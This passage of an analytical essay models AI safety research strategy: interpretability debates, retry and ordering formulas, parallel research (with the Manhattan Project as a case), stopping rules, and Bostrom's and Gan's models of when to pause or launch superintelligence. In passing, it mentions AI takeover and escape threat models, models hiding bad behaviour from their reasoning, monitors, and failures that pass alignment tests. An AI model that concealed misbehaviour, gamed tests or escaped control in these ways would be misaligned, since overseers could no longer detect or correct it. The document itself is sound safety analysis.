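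In October 2026, the ambitious side gained new evidence from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early examples of neurons with several unrelated jobs. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counts their positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

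Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that neurons are active in limited circumstances and that short descriptions can predict when. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity increased the prediction error by only 2.9% in models that divide their work among specialised subnetworks. testingthewaters also regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

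If these results hold up, they remove one of DeepMind's obstacles, the mixing of concepts within neurons. But knowing what each neuron does is still a long way from knowing what a model will do, because that also depends on how the neurons work in combination.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved in the pragmatic direction. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that its interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Over the past year, Anthropic has increasingly needed interpretability tools to investigate incidents and to catch bad behaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the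 main defence.

### Applying the break-even test

Neither side puts numbers on its position. Suppose, then, that the example plan uses pragmatic methods, takes three years and has a 40% chance of working. Waiting for deeper understanding would delay the plan but make it more likely to work. With no fallback, the success probability would have to rise to at least the following levels:

| Extra time | Hazard 0.11 a year | Hazard 0.20 a year | Hazard 0.33 a year |
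|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45% | 49% | 56% |
| 3 years | 56% | 73% | Impossible |
| 7 years | 86% | Impossible | Impossible |

If understanding takes a decade, the longest delay applies. A defender of ambitious work, commenting on Gao's essay, considers a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. At a hazard of 0.20, no improvement could justify delaying the example plan that long. If AI agents cut the delay to three years, the plan would need a success probability of 73% to justify the wait.

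That figure has to account for the chance that the research fails. Suppose complete understanding would raise the plan's chance of success to 90%, but the chance would be only 40% if the researchers didn't achieve it. A three-year delay would then be worthwhile only if they had at least a 66% chance of achieving it in that time.

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the chance of achieving complete understanding, rather than about the deadline. Google DeepMind says it would still want quick feedback from experiments if AGI were 20 years away. With an even chance of the deadline arriving within 20 years, the hazard is about 0.035 a year, and a three-year delay would be worthwhile if the chance of achieving complete understanding were only 9%. A team that still wouldn't wait must think the chance is even lower, or that solving a series of smaller practical problems would produce the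 same knowledge sooner. The defender of ambitious work similarly guesses that opponents mostly doubt whether any existing programme is promising.

Goodfire's results are therefore more relevant to this dispute than another forecast of when AGI will arrive. They should make researchers more optimistic about complete understanding, but someone who started at 20% would need to become much more optimistic to justify a three-year delay, given the hazard in the example.

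A team can support ambitious research without delaying its plan. Suppose it moves a few researchers to this work, which lowers the plan's success probability from 40% to 39%, and finishes the plan on schedule whatever they find. If complete understanding would raise the success probability to 90%, as before, the move raises the overall chance of success as long as the researchers have at least a 2% chance of reaching that understanding in time for the team to use it.

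## Plan for more than one attempt

In the calculations so far, the team gets one attempt, and the plan fails if the method doesn't work. But a team that notices the failure before anyone relies on the method can try again, as in the loop of audits and retraining that Bowman proposed on Anthropic's alignment blog.

### What retrying is worth

Suppose each attempt takes d years and works with probability p, and the team always notices a failure before it does any harm. Let V be the chance that the team succeeds before the deadline, however many attempts it takes. The first attempt finishes in time with probability exp(−hd). It then either works or leaves the team where it started, with the same chance V as before. So

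V = exp(−hd) × (p + (1 − p)V)

and solving for V gives

V = p/(p + exp(hd) − 1)

For the example plan, with its three-year attempts, V is 32.7%, compared with 22.0% for a single attempt. The gain is modest because the second attempt doesn't finish until year 6. If the team can keep its test and its computing setup, a repeat takes only the 26 months needed for the search, the confirmation and the handover, and V rises to 35.9%.

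Shorter attempts benefit much more from retrying. If an attempt takes one year and works with probability 40%, V is 64.4%. Doubling the success probability raises V to 78.3%, and halving the length of an attempt raises it to 79.2%, so speed and quality are worth about the same. With only one attempt, quality is worth much more. Doubling the success probability then raises the chance of winning from 32.7% to 65.5%, while halving the length raises it only to 36.2%.

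This is because V depends only on the ratio of p to exp(hd) − 1. When attempts are short, exp(hd) − 1 is close to hd, so the ratio is roughly p/(hd). This is the expected number of successes per year of trying, p/d, divided by the hazard, h. A team that makes two attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, therefore does about as well as a team that makes one attempt a year with a 40% chance.

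Retrying also means that a delay to each attempt has to raise the success probability by more to be worthwhile. In the example plan, a three-month audit of every attempt has to add 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when there is only one attempt. If a team's attempts take six months, the same audit makes each one 50% longer and has to raise the success probability from 40% to 62%. The team can avoid much of this delay by auditing only the methods that have passed every quicker test.

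The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of working, but a failure is often evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with each attempt having a 70% chance of working, or hard, with each having a 10% chance. The first attempt still has a 40% chance. If it fails, the problem is probably hard, and the second attempt has only a 25% chance. With year-long attempts, V is 53.5% instead of 64.4%.

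### Which approach to try first

A team may have several approaches instead of one that it can repeat. Suppose approach A, a small change to existing training, takes half a year and works with probability 20%. Approach B, an entirely new training method, takes four years and works with probability 60%. At a hazard of 0.20, a team that can try only one approach would win 18.1% of the time with A and 27.0% with B, so B is better.

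If the team can try both, it should start with A. Its chance of winning when A goes first is

p_A × exp(−hd_A) + (1 − p_A) × p_B × exp(−h(d_A + d_B))

The chance when B goes first is the same expression with the letters swapped. Subtracting one from the other and cancelling the terms they share leaves a simple test. A should go first if

p_A/(exp(hd_A) − 1) > p_B/(exp(hd_B) − 1)

Here the left side is 1.90 and the right side is 0.49. Trying A and then B succeeds 37.6% of the time, compared with 30.2% for B and then A. Trying A first delays B by six months, whereas trying B first delays A by four years.

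With more than two approaches, the team should try them in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. If two adjacent approaches are in the wrong order, swapping them helps without affecting the others, so the team can keep swapping until all of them are in order. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) uses this argument to prove a version of the rule for options that all take the same time to inspect.

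The rule is a special case of an economics result from Weitzman (1979), *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Weitzman imagined a searcher facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, a cost of opening it and a wait before the contents become known. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking that reward and opening the box. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

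If a box is free to open and holds a reward of 1 with probability p, its reservation price is p/(p + exp(hd) − 1), which is the retry formula. Weitzman explains that the two match because a box's reservation price is also what the searcher could expect from an endless supply of identical boxes. The team can therefore rank different approaches by how well it would do if it could repeat each one forever. Weitzman discounted later rewards at an interest rate, but noted that the discount could also represent the chance of an accident that ends the search, as the deadline does here.

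The project that is worth most on its own is not necessarily the one to start with. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two production processes. Alpha would save 100 or 55, with even odds, while omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5 against omega's 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because it can stop searching if omega succeeds and try alpha if omega fails.

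The team can also use the ratio to decide when to give up on a quick approach. If every new version of A had a 20% chance of working, regardless of earlier failures, the team should never switch to B. More realistically, the chance falls with each failure, and the team should switch once the next six-month attempt has less than about a 5% chance of working.

A known deadline can reverse the order. If the deadline is certain to fall four years and three months from now, B has to start within three months to finish in time. Starting with A then succeeds 20% of the time, and starting with B succeeds 60% of the time. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) constructs a similar case in which each box has its own deadline, and a searcher who follows Weitzman's order lets a good box expire while opening another.

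### When a failure passes the tests

A false pass is a failed attempt that the available tests accept as a success. The team then stops looking, gives the method to the engineers, and gets no second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests might have led to a false pass if the researchers had not looked inside the model.

Suppose the team always notices when B fails, but some of A's failures pass the tests and the team acts on them. Trying A before B then loses part of its advantage, because the team never tries B after a false pass on A. With no fallback, B should go first if more than about 38% of A's failures pass. If there is a fallback with a 20% chance of working, and a false pass would use it up, that threshold falls to about 22%.

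False passes change the retry formula too. If a share f of failures pass, the chance of success becomes

V = p/(exp(hd) − (1 − p)(1 − f))

With no false passes, this is the earlier formula. If every failure passes, it becomes p × exp(−hd), the chance of winning with a single attempt. The table starts from year-long attempts that work 40% of the time and compares the two improvements:

| Share of failures that pass | No improvement | Attempts take half as long | Attempts are twice as likely to work |
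|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.4% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 64.0% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The two improvements are nearly equal only if the tests are close to perfect. If 20% of failed attempts pass the tests, even making attempts instantaneous would lead to eventual success only 77% of the time, because faster attempts also bring the first false pass sooner. Doubling the success probability leaves fewer failures that could pass.

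Working fast is safe when the team will notice a failure, the failure will do little damage, and there will be time to try again. A researcher who tests training methods on a small model in a sealed environment usually meets all three conditions and should work as fast as possible. A developer who is about to give a powerful model control of its own servers may meet none of them.

### Failures that end the search

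Even a failure that everyone notices can rule out another attempt. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers could not reach it to make repairs, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe never received another message and the engineers could not correct the mistake.

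Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI would present the same difficulty, because people could not try again if it killed them. Earlier attempts teach something, but perhaps not enough. NASA had experience with other probes when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but still lost it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over eleven months in space, and no test on Earth had fully reproduced those conditions.

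Joe Carlsmith agrees in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that there may be a first moment when an AI could take over if it chose to, and that people would then depend on its motives. But he points out that people can learn from smaller failures before then, such as catching a weaker AI trying to escape. The moon landing worked the first time because its engineers had practised under similar conditions with less at stake. Carlsmith also thinks developers should try to keep any single AI from ever being able to take over, though he expects it to be harder to keep a group of AIs from being able to do so together.

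Some researchers are more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are so expensive and progress is so smooth. He made this argument before METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, which suggests that developers have less time to notice a failure in one model before the next arrives. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, also values being able to improve safeguards with each model, but he told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't yet superhuman.

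The two sides disagree about how well lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Suppose a team looks for a method through year-long attempts on weak models, and the method then has to work the first time on a much stronger one. The team's chance of success is V × q, where V is the chance of finding a method that works on the weak models and q is the chance that such a method also works on the strong one. With V at 64.4%, raising q by ten points adds 6.4 points to the chance of success, whatever q is. Halving the length of the attempts adds 8.9 points if q is 60%, but only 1.5 if q is 10%. Someone with Garriga-Alonso's outlook should therefore want faster experiments, and someone with Yudkowsky's should want experiments that more closely resemble the final situation.

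One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes a time limit from a critical try, where trying is itself likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid on course for Earth imposes a time limit, but if there is time to send two missions, lessons from the first can improve the second. A plan can face both a time limit and a critical try. The deadline hazard covers only the time limit, so a low hazard does not make it safe to hurry a step that the team can take only once.

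### Trying several approaches at once

If the team has the resources to start A and B together, its chance of winning is 39.7%, compared with 37.6% for A then B. The gain is small because A is so quick that waiting for it delays B by only six months. Running approaches in parallel saves more time when each is slow.

The gain disappears if the two approaches compete for the same people. Suppose the team splits in half, each half works at half speed, and everyone joins B once A is finished. A now takes a year instead of six months. B gets half a year's worth of work done in that time and still finishes after four and a half years, as it would have if A had gone first. Delaying A without speeding up B lowers the team's chance of winning to 35.9%. The team needs extra staff or computers to gain from running both at once.

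The economist Richard Nelson showed in 1961 that paying for a second approach can even save money. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it reveals a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the project costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. Building two at the same time lowers the averages to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the air force is more likely to have a good design to finish.

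Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. Scherer points out that the air force could build one, look at the result, and start another only if the design was poor. Building up to three prototypes in a row costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. At a deadline hazard of 0.20 a year, the aircraft would be ready in time 37% of the time with this sequential method and 44% with two prototypes at once. The parallel method costs $7.6 million more and raises the chance of being ready in time by about seven and a half percentage points, so the choice depends on how much being ready in time is worth.

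Most projects can mix the two methods. In Scherer's calculations for research where each trial has a 1% chance of success, splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, because a success in the first round made the second unnecessary. Using three or four rounds added little further profit.

Parallel approaches, like layered checks, help less if they fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, B would work whenever A does, so B has only a 50% chance once A has failed. Running both at once then succeeds 36.1% of the time, compared with 39.7% if the approaches are independent and 45.1% if A works only in cases where B would fail. Each approach's individual odds are the same in all three cases.

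*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how a sample of alignment techniques could fail and recommends favouring research on techniques whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading ones. The comparison is exploratory, but it gives a reason to fund an approach that is less likely to succeed than its rivals.

AI research agents could make parallel work easier, because a developer with enough processors can run a second team of agents without taking people off the first. But if both teams use copies of the same model, they may overlook the same problems.

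### The routes to the atomic bomb

The best-known case of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its leaders feared that Germany would build one first. They needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which they had to make in a nuclear reactor.

On 23 May 1942 the committee in charge of the US atomic bomb project reviewed three methods of separating uranium and one of making plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, it could not identify a front-runner, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had warned that dropping some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the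 warning and follows what happened to each method.

The Manhattan Project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge separation method on 12 November 1942, although it had been among the favourites a year earlier. They sent the other three routes to full-scale construction without pilot plants, while reviewers still disagreed about which was best. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium, but Conant thought the electromagnetic method might be the only one that could deliver a uranium bomb in 1944. On 28 December, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, and a compromise version of the electromagnetic plant.

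By the spring of 1944, every route was in trouble. Neither uranium plant was enriching well enough. Tests then showed that the chain reaction in plutonium would start too early for the planned bomb to work, since it fired one piece of material into another. Since the routes had seemed so different, a manager might have expected at least one to be on schedule.

The project recovered partly because it had kept alternatives available. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been working on implosion, a design that squeezes the material from all sides. In the summer, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of the laboratory onto that design. He also suggested adding thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had earlier passed over, to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. By April 1945, it worked best to send uranium through all three processes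 in turn. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August used uranium, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium in an implosion design.

Lenfle concludes that theories of parallel research overlook the possibility of combining approaches. They assume the manager will pick one approach, but the uranium processes succeeded as stages of a single process. The formula for A and B makes the same assumption. If a team can combine two partly successful methods, the formula underestimates the value of running them in parallel.

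Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the bill up to the end of 1945:

| Route | Cost in dollars of the time |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478 million |
| Plutonium works at Hanford | $390 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant | $16 million |
| Whole project | $1,890 million |

The four routes took about three-quarters of the money. The leaders added the cheapest one last, and it took under 1% of the total. Few research programmes could pay for three full-scale plants before knowing whether any of them would work. Even this programme ran short of skilled workers and copper, which money could not immediately buy. The electromagnetic plant needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

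The Manhattan Project is also famous because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often such spending succeeds. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel development mainly for the early stages, where a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. The chemical company DuPont worked this way in 1934, when it made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and developed five of them further. An alignment team's position is usually closer to DuPont's than to the Manhattan Project's, because the team can try dozens of methods on small models for the price of one large training run.

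## Decide how long to keep improving before acting

A team with a finished method could keep looking for faults before using it, and each extra month would make the method a little more likely to work. But the deadline might arrive in the meantime, so at some point the team does better to hand over the method as it is.

### The stopping rule

Let R be the risk that the method fails if the team uses it now, which is 1 − p. Suppose that further work reduces this risk at a constant proportional rate k, so that t years of work take it from R₀ to R₀ × exp(−kt). If the team waits t years and then acts, its chance of success is

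exp(−ht) × (1 − R₀ × exp(−kt))

where h is the deadline hazard, as before. Each year of waiting adds success probability at the rate kR, while the deadline removes it at the rate h(1 − R). When R is large, there are many faults left to fix and not much to lose, so waiting tends to pay. As R falls, the gain shrinks and the loss grows. The team should act when the two are equal:

kR = h(1 − R), which gives R = h/(h + k)

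Under the break-even test, a delay of Δt is worthwhile if p′/p exceeds exp(hΔt). When Δt is very short, p′/p is about 1 + kRΔt/(1 − R) and exp(hΔt) is about 1 + hΔt, so the delay is worthwhile as long as kR/(1 − R) is greater than h.

With a starting risk of 50% and a hazard of 0.20 a year, the rule gives these results:

| Rate k | Fall in risk over a year | Best wait | Risk when the team acts | Chance of success |
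|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 1.0 years | 33% | 54% |
| 1 | 63% | 1.1 years | 17% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.7 years | 6% | 82% |

Waiting longest makes sense when progress is neither slow nor very fast. Slow progress removes too little risk to justify the danger of waiting, while very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove. At this hazard and starting risk, no rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 14 months.

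After three years, the example plan produces a method with a 60% risk of failure. If further work reduces that risk at a rate of 0.4 per year, the team should keep improving the method for about another 18 months, which lowers the risk to 33% and raises the plan's chance of winning from 22.0% to 27.3%. If the rate is below about 0.13 per year, the team should hand over the method immediately.

To use the rule, a team needs a recent estimate of k. Suppose three months of work reduced the estimated risk by a tenth, which makes k about 0.42 a year. If the risk is now 40%, another year at that rate would be worth 0.28 against a hazard of 0.20, so the team should continue. If the risk is now 30%, another year would be worth only 0.18, so the team should stop. A fall in the estimated risk counts only if the method has improved, and hasn't just become better at passing the team's tests.

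Acting slightly too early or too late lowers the chance of success only a little. At k = 1, an error of six months lowers it by about two percentage points, whereas acting immediately lowers it by 17.

The team should look further ahead than the next month, though. Suppose it has to wait six months for processors, during which the risk stays at 50%, and can then reduce the risk at a rate of 3. If it waits for the processors and then follows the rule, it succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 50% if it acts now. A team that looked only one month ahead would miss this gain, because the risk doesn't fall in the first month.

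A fallback is another reason to wait longer. If a faulty method would use up a fallback that works with probability b, the team should act when R = h(1 − b)/(h + k). With k = 1 and b = 20%, the best wait grows from 1.1 years to 1.3 years.

### When to launch a superintelligence

The same calculation applies to the much larger decision of when to build a superintelligent AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal model by Binder (2021) in which humanity can choose when to build it. Like McAleese, Binder weighs a safer AI against longer exposure to other threats, so the model has the same stopping rule, with the yearly risk of extinction from those threats in place of the deadline hazard.

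If that risk is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk is down to about 1%. A government that feared destruction in a war might put its own yearly risk at 1%, and would then accept an AI risk of about 9%. People who feel threatened should therefore be willing to launch sooner, even if everyone agrees on how safe the AI is.

Bostrom instead asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care only about how long and how well they live. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because people are going to die anyway and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing.

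His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk that the AI immediately kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

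The 97% figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it says little about when to launch, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom himself replied to a reader that he didn't mean such a risk was acceptable. His next model includes waiting. People die at a rate of 2.5% a year before the launch and 0.07% a year after it, and life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when

R = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + k)

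This is the stopping rule again, with ordinary mortality as the hazard and a small correction because people still sometimes die after the launch. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, they should launch at a risk of about 19%. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
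| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader found the mistake by rerunning the model, and the corrected figure matches the formula.

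Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount the future at 3% a year, it grows to 11.3 years, because they care less about the distant centuries they stand to gain. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If people are also averse to gambling with their lives, it rises to 8.4 years, and they launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%.

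In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. The paper does favour an immediate launch when the risk is low or when waiting barely reduces it. But for someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects steady progress, it favours a delay of years, much longer than the year or two that Amodei has asked for. Bostrom also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

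### Whose future counts

Most critics object to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit points out that besides long and pleasant lives, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argues that by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

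Bostrom replies that this moral view might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", though he doesn't consider it the correct one. He thinks it is worth working out what each view implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations, but says this is very different from not minding if there are none.

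A little concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Their remaining life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum, so giving up a little of it can make the launch much safer.

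The other main complaint is that Bostrom barely considers ways of extending life without superintelligence. He does model a fall in mortality before the launch, and says that a foreseeable cure for ageing could justify waiting as long as 50 years. But a commenter notes that he never estimates how likely such a cure is, even though it could overturn his conclusions. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He says it has been slow so far, but that less capable AI might speed it up. He also points out that a nuclear war or engineered pandemic could kill many people during the wait, even if humanity eventually recovered.

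People who follow the model would not postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls while they wait. The rule sets a level of risk, and once safety work reaches that level, the remaining delay is zero. This answers a further, weaker objection from a reader, who worries that a population that always has 40 years left on average would calculate the same delay every year.

Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is really about h. The table below always starts from a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

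| What waiting risks | Hazard per year | Launch when the risk is | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other threats | 0.001 | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Ordinary deaths of people alive now | 0.025 | 19% | 9 years |
| The deadline in the example plan | 0.20 | 65% | None |

For someone who values future generations as much as people alive today, deaths from old age take away very little of what they care about, because humanity continues. For them, waiting is dangerous only if something else could permanently ruin the future. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

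The last row is closest to a developer's actual position. A team that expects someone else to build a dangerous system soon can't wait 38 years, whatever it thinks about future generations. Its moral views affect how hard it should try to lower that hazard, but they hardly affect when it should act as long as the hazard stays at 0.20.

### Pausing before or after the AI exists

So far, safety work has reduced the risk at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects the risk to fall much faster once researchers have the actual system, since they could then test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. Progress would slow again once they had made the easiest improvements.

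In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, compared with 6% over 1.3 years of waiting beforehand.

The best plan in this scenario is usually a short pause between building the system and launching it. The best length is about 9 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. Bostrom also models a developer that decides when to launch from the results of safety tests instead of fixing the date in advance.

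If people could also choose when to build the system, those who start from a 50% risk should build it immediately instead of waiting five years, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the five-year wait raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%. That might be worthwhile for people who would otherwise spend those years ageing, but it is a very bad choice for anyone who counts future generations and puts the risk from other threats at 0.1% a year.

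The late pause also looks good partly because Bostrom assumes that waiting is no more dangerous once the system exists. He acknowledges that AI systems just short of AGI might spread bioweapons or start wars. If the death rate doubled at that point, the best pause with a 20% starting risk would shrink from 9 months to less than 4.

Under the stopping rule, if the risk at launch would be about 50%, a year of work at the fast initial rate is worth 1.20, compared with 0.05 for a year of work before the system exists. A month's pause is therefore better late than early, unless the late hazard is more than 1.15 a year higher. That is a large difference, but a developer might well face it if a rival could steal or copy its system within months.

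Gan examines the same question with a model in which the AI is dangerous while researchers study it. The model starts when the Automated Coder arrives. At some point, a developer pauses for 12 months and uses the computing power that would have gone to improving its AI for safety research instead. Without the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Pausing at the very start lowers the risk to 15%, and no later date lowers it further.

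Even if the productivity of safety research tripled over the whole period, the developer should still pause at the start. Waiting is better only if much of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models. If half of it becomes useless and productivity triples, the best time to start the pause is a little after month 9, and the risk is 27% instead of 30%. So the gain from choosing the right month is small compared with the gain from pausing at all.

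A developer can also pause too late. If safety research gets only its usual share of computing power, a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer.

This conflicts less with Bostrom than it seems. Even Gan's earliest pause comes after AI has automated software engineering, when researchers already have a very capable system to study. Both models support saving most of the extra time until then. They differ on whether the developer should build the final system before pausing.

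### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Someone who knows k can use the stopping rule to find the best date. A regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows k, and may want to promise both to keep the risk below a ceiling and not to delay development long enough for a rival to catch up. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises.

The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that development at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that there is room to delay by about a year. The group also thinks the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

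Gan uses the fall from 75% to 40% to work out how productive safety research would have to be. If the fall came entirely from a 12-month pause at the start, with 5% of computing power going to safety, each month of research would remove 8.3% of all later danger. Putting all the computing power into safety gives researchers 20 times as much, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so they learn only 2.7 times as fast. At that speed, they halve the later danger every 2.9 months.

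Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The developer therefore has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes 17.2 months of learning. To fit that learning into the 30 months available, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan's calculation assumes.

That is a minimum, because a developer that puts everything into safety never builds the AI. Gan also gives a schedule in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develops the AI at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. With this schedule, the developer keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any schedule would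 work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers also go without any service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, the developer would need to spend only 7.5 months on safety research before resuming development. Customers would then lose about 4%, and the risk would again be about 8%. Better evidence about safety research could therefore shorten the delay by months.

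All of these numbers are scenario values, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A productivity of 0.57 means 57% of a figure that Gan inferred from forecasters' opinions and an assumption about what a pause would achieve. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion each time, and got the same bounds. But a developer with a lower risk and the original ceiling would need less research.

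In the model, a government that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces nothing useful in the extra year, the risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous AI models are in use for longer.

### What a year of safety work buys

Without measurements, a team has to rely on researchers' guesses about k. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered one in an online discussion of whether Anthropic takes "technical philosophy" seriously enough. He guessed that a well-run one-year pause at a moderately competent company would reduce the risk to 20%, from around 40% with a token effort at safety. The pause would happen at about the time AI fully automates AI research. It would take a year's worth of the company's resources, so using half its researchers and computing power for two years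 would also count. He said he had very low confidence in these numbers.

The guesses so far differ enormously:

| Source | Risk before and after a year | Rate k | Highest hazard at which the full year pays | Best wait at a hazard of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 50% to 49% | 0.02 | 0.02 | None |
| Greenblatt | 40% to 20% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 10 months |
| AI Futures Project, as Gan uses it | 75% to 40% | 0.63 | 0.88 | 22 months |

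Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project imply similar rates of progress, but the AI Futures Project's year-long pause is worth much more. It reduces the risk from 75% to 40%, which more than doubles the chance of success, from 25% to 60%. In Greenblatt's estimate, the risk falls from 40% to 20%, which raises the chance of success by only a third, from 60% to 80%. People who are more pessimistic about AI should therefore be willing to wait longer, as long as they think waiting helps.

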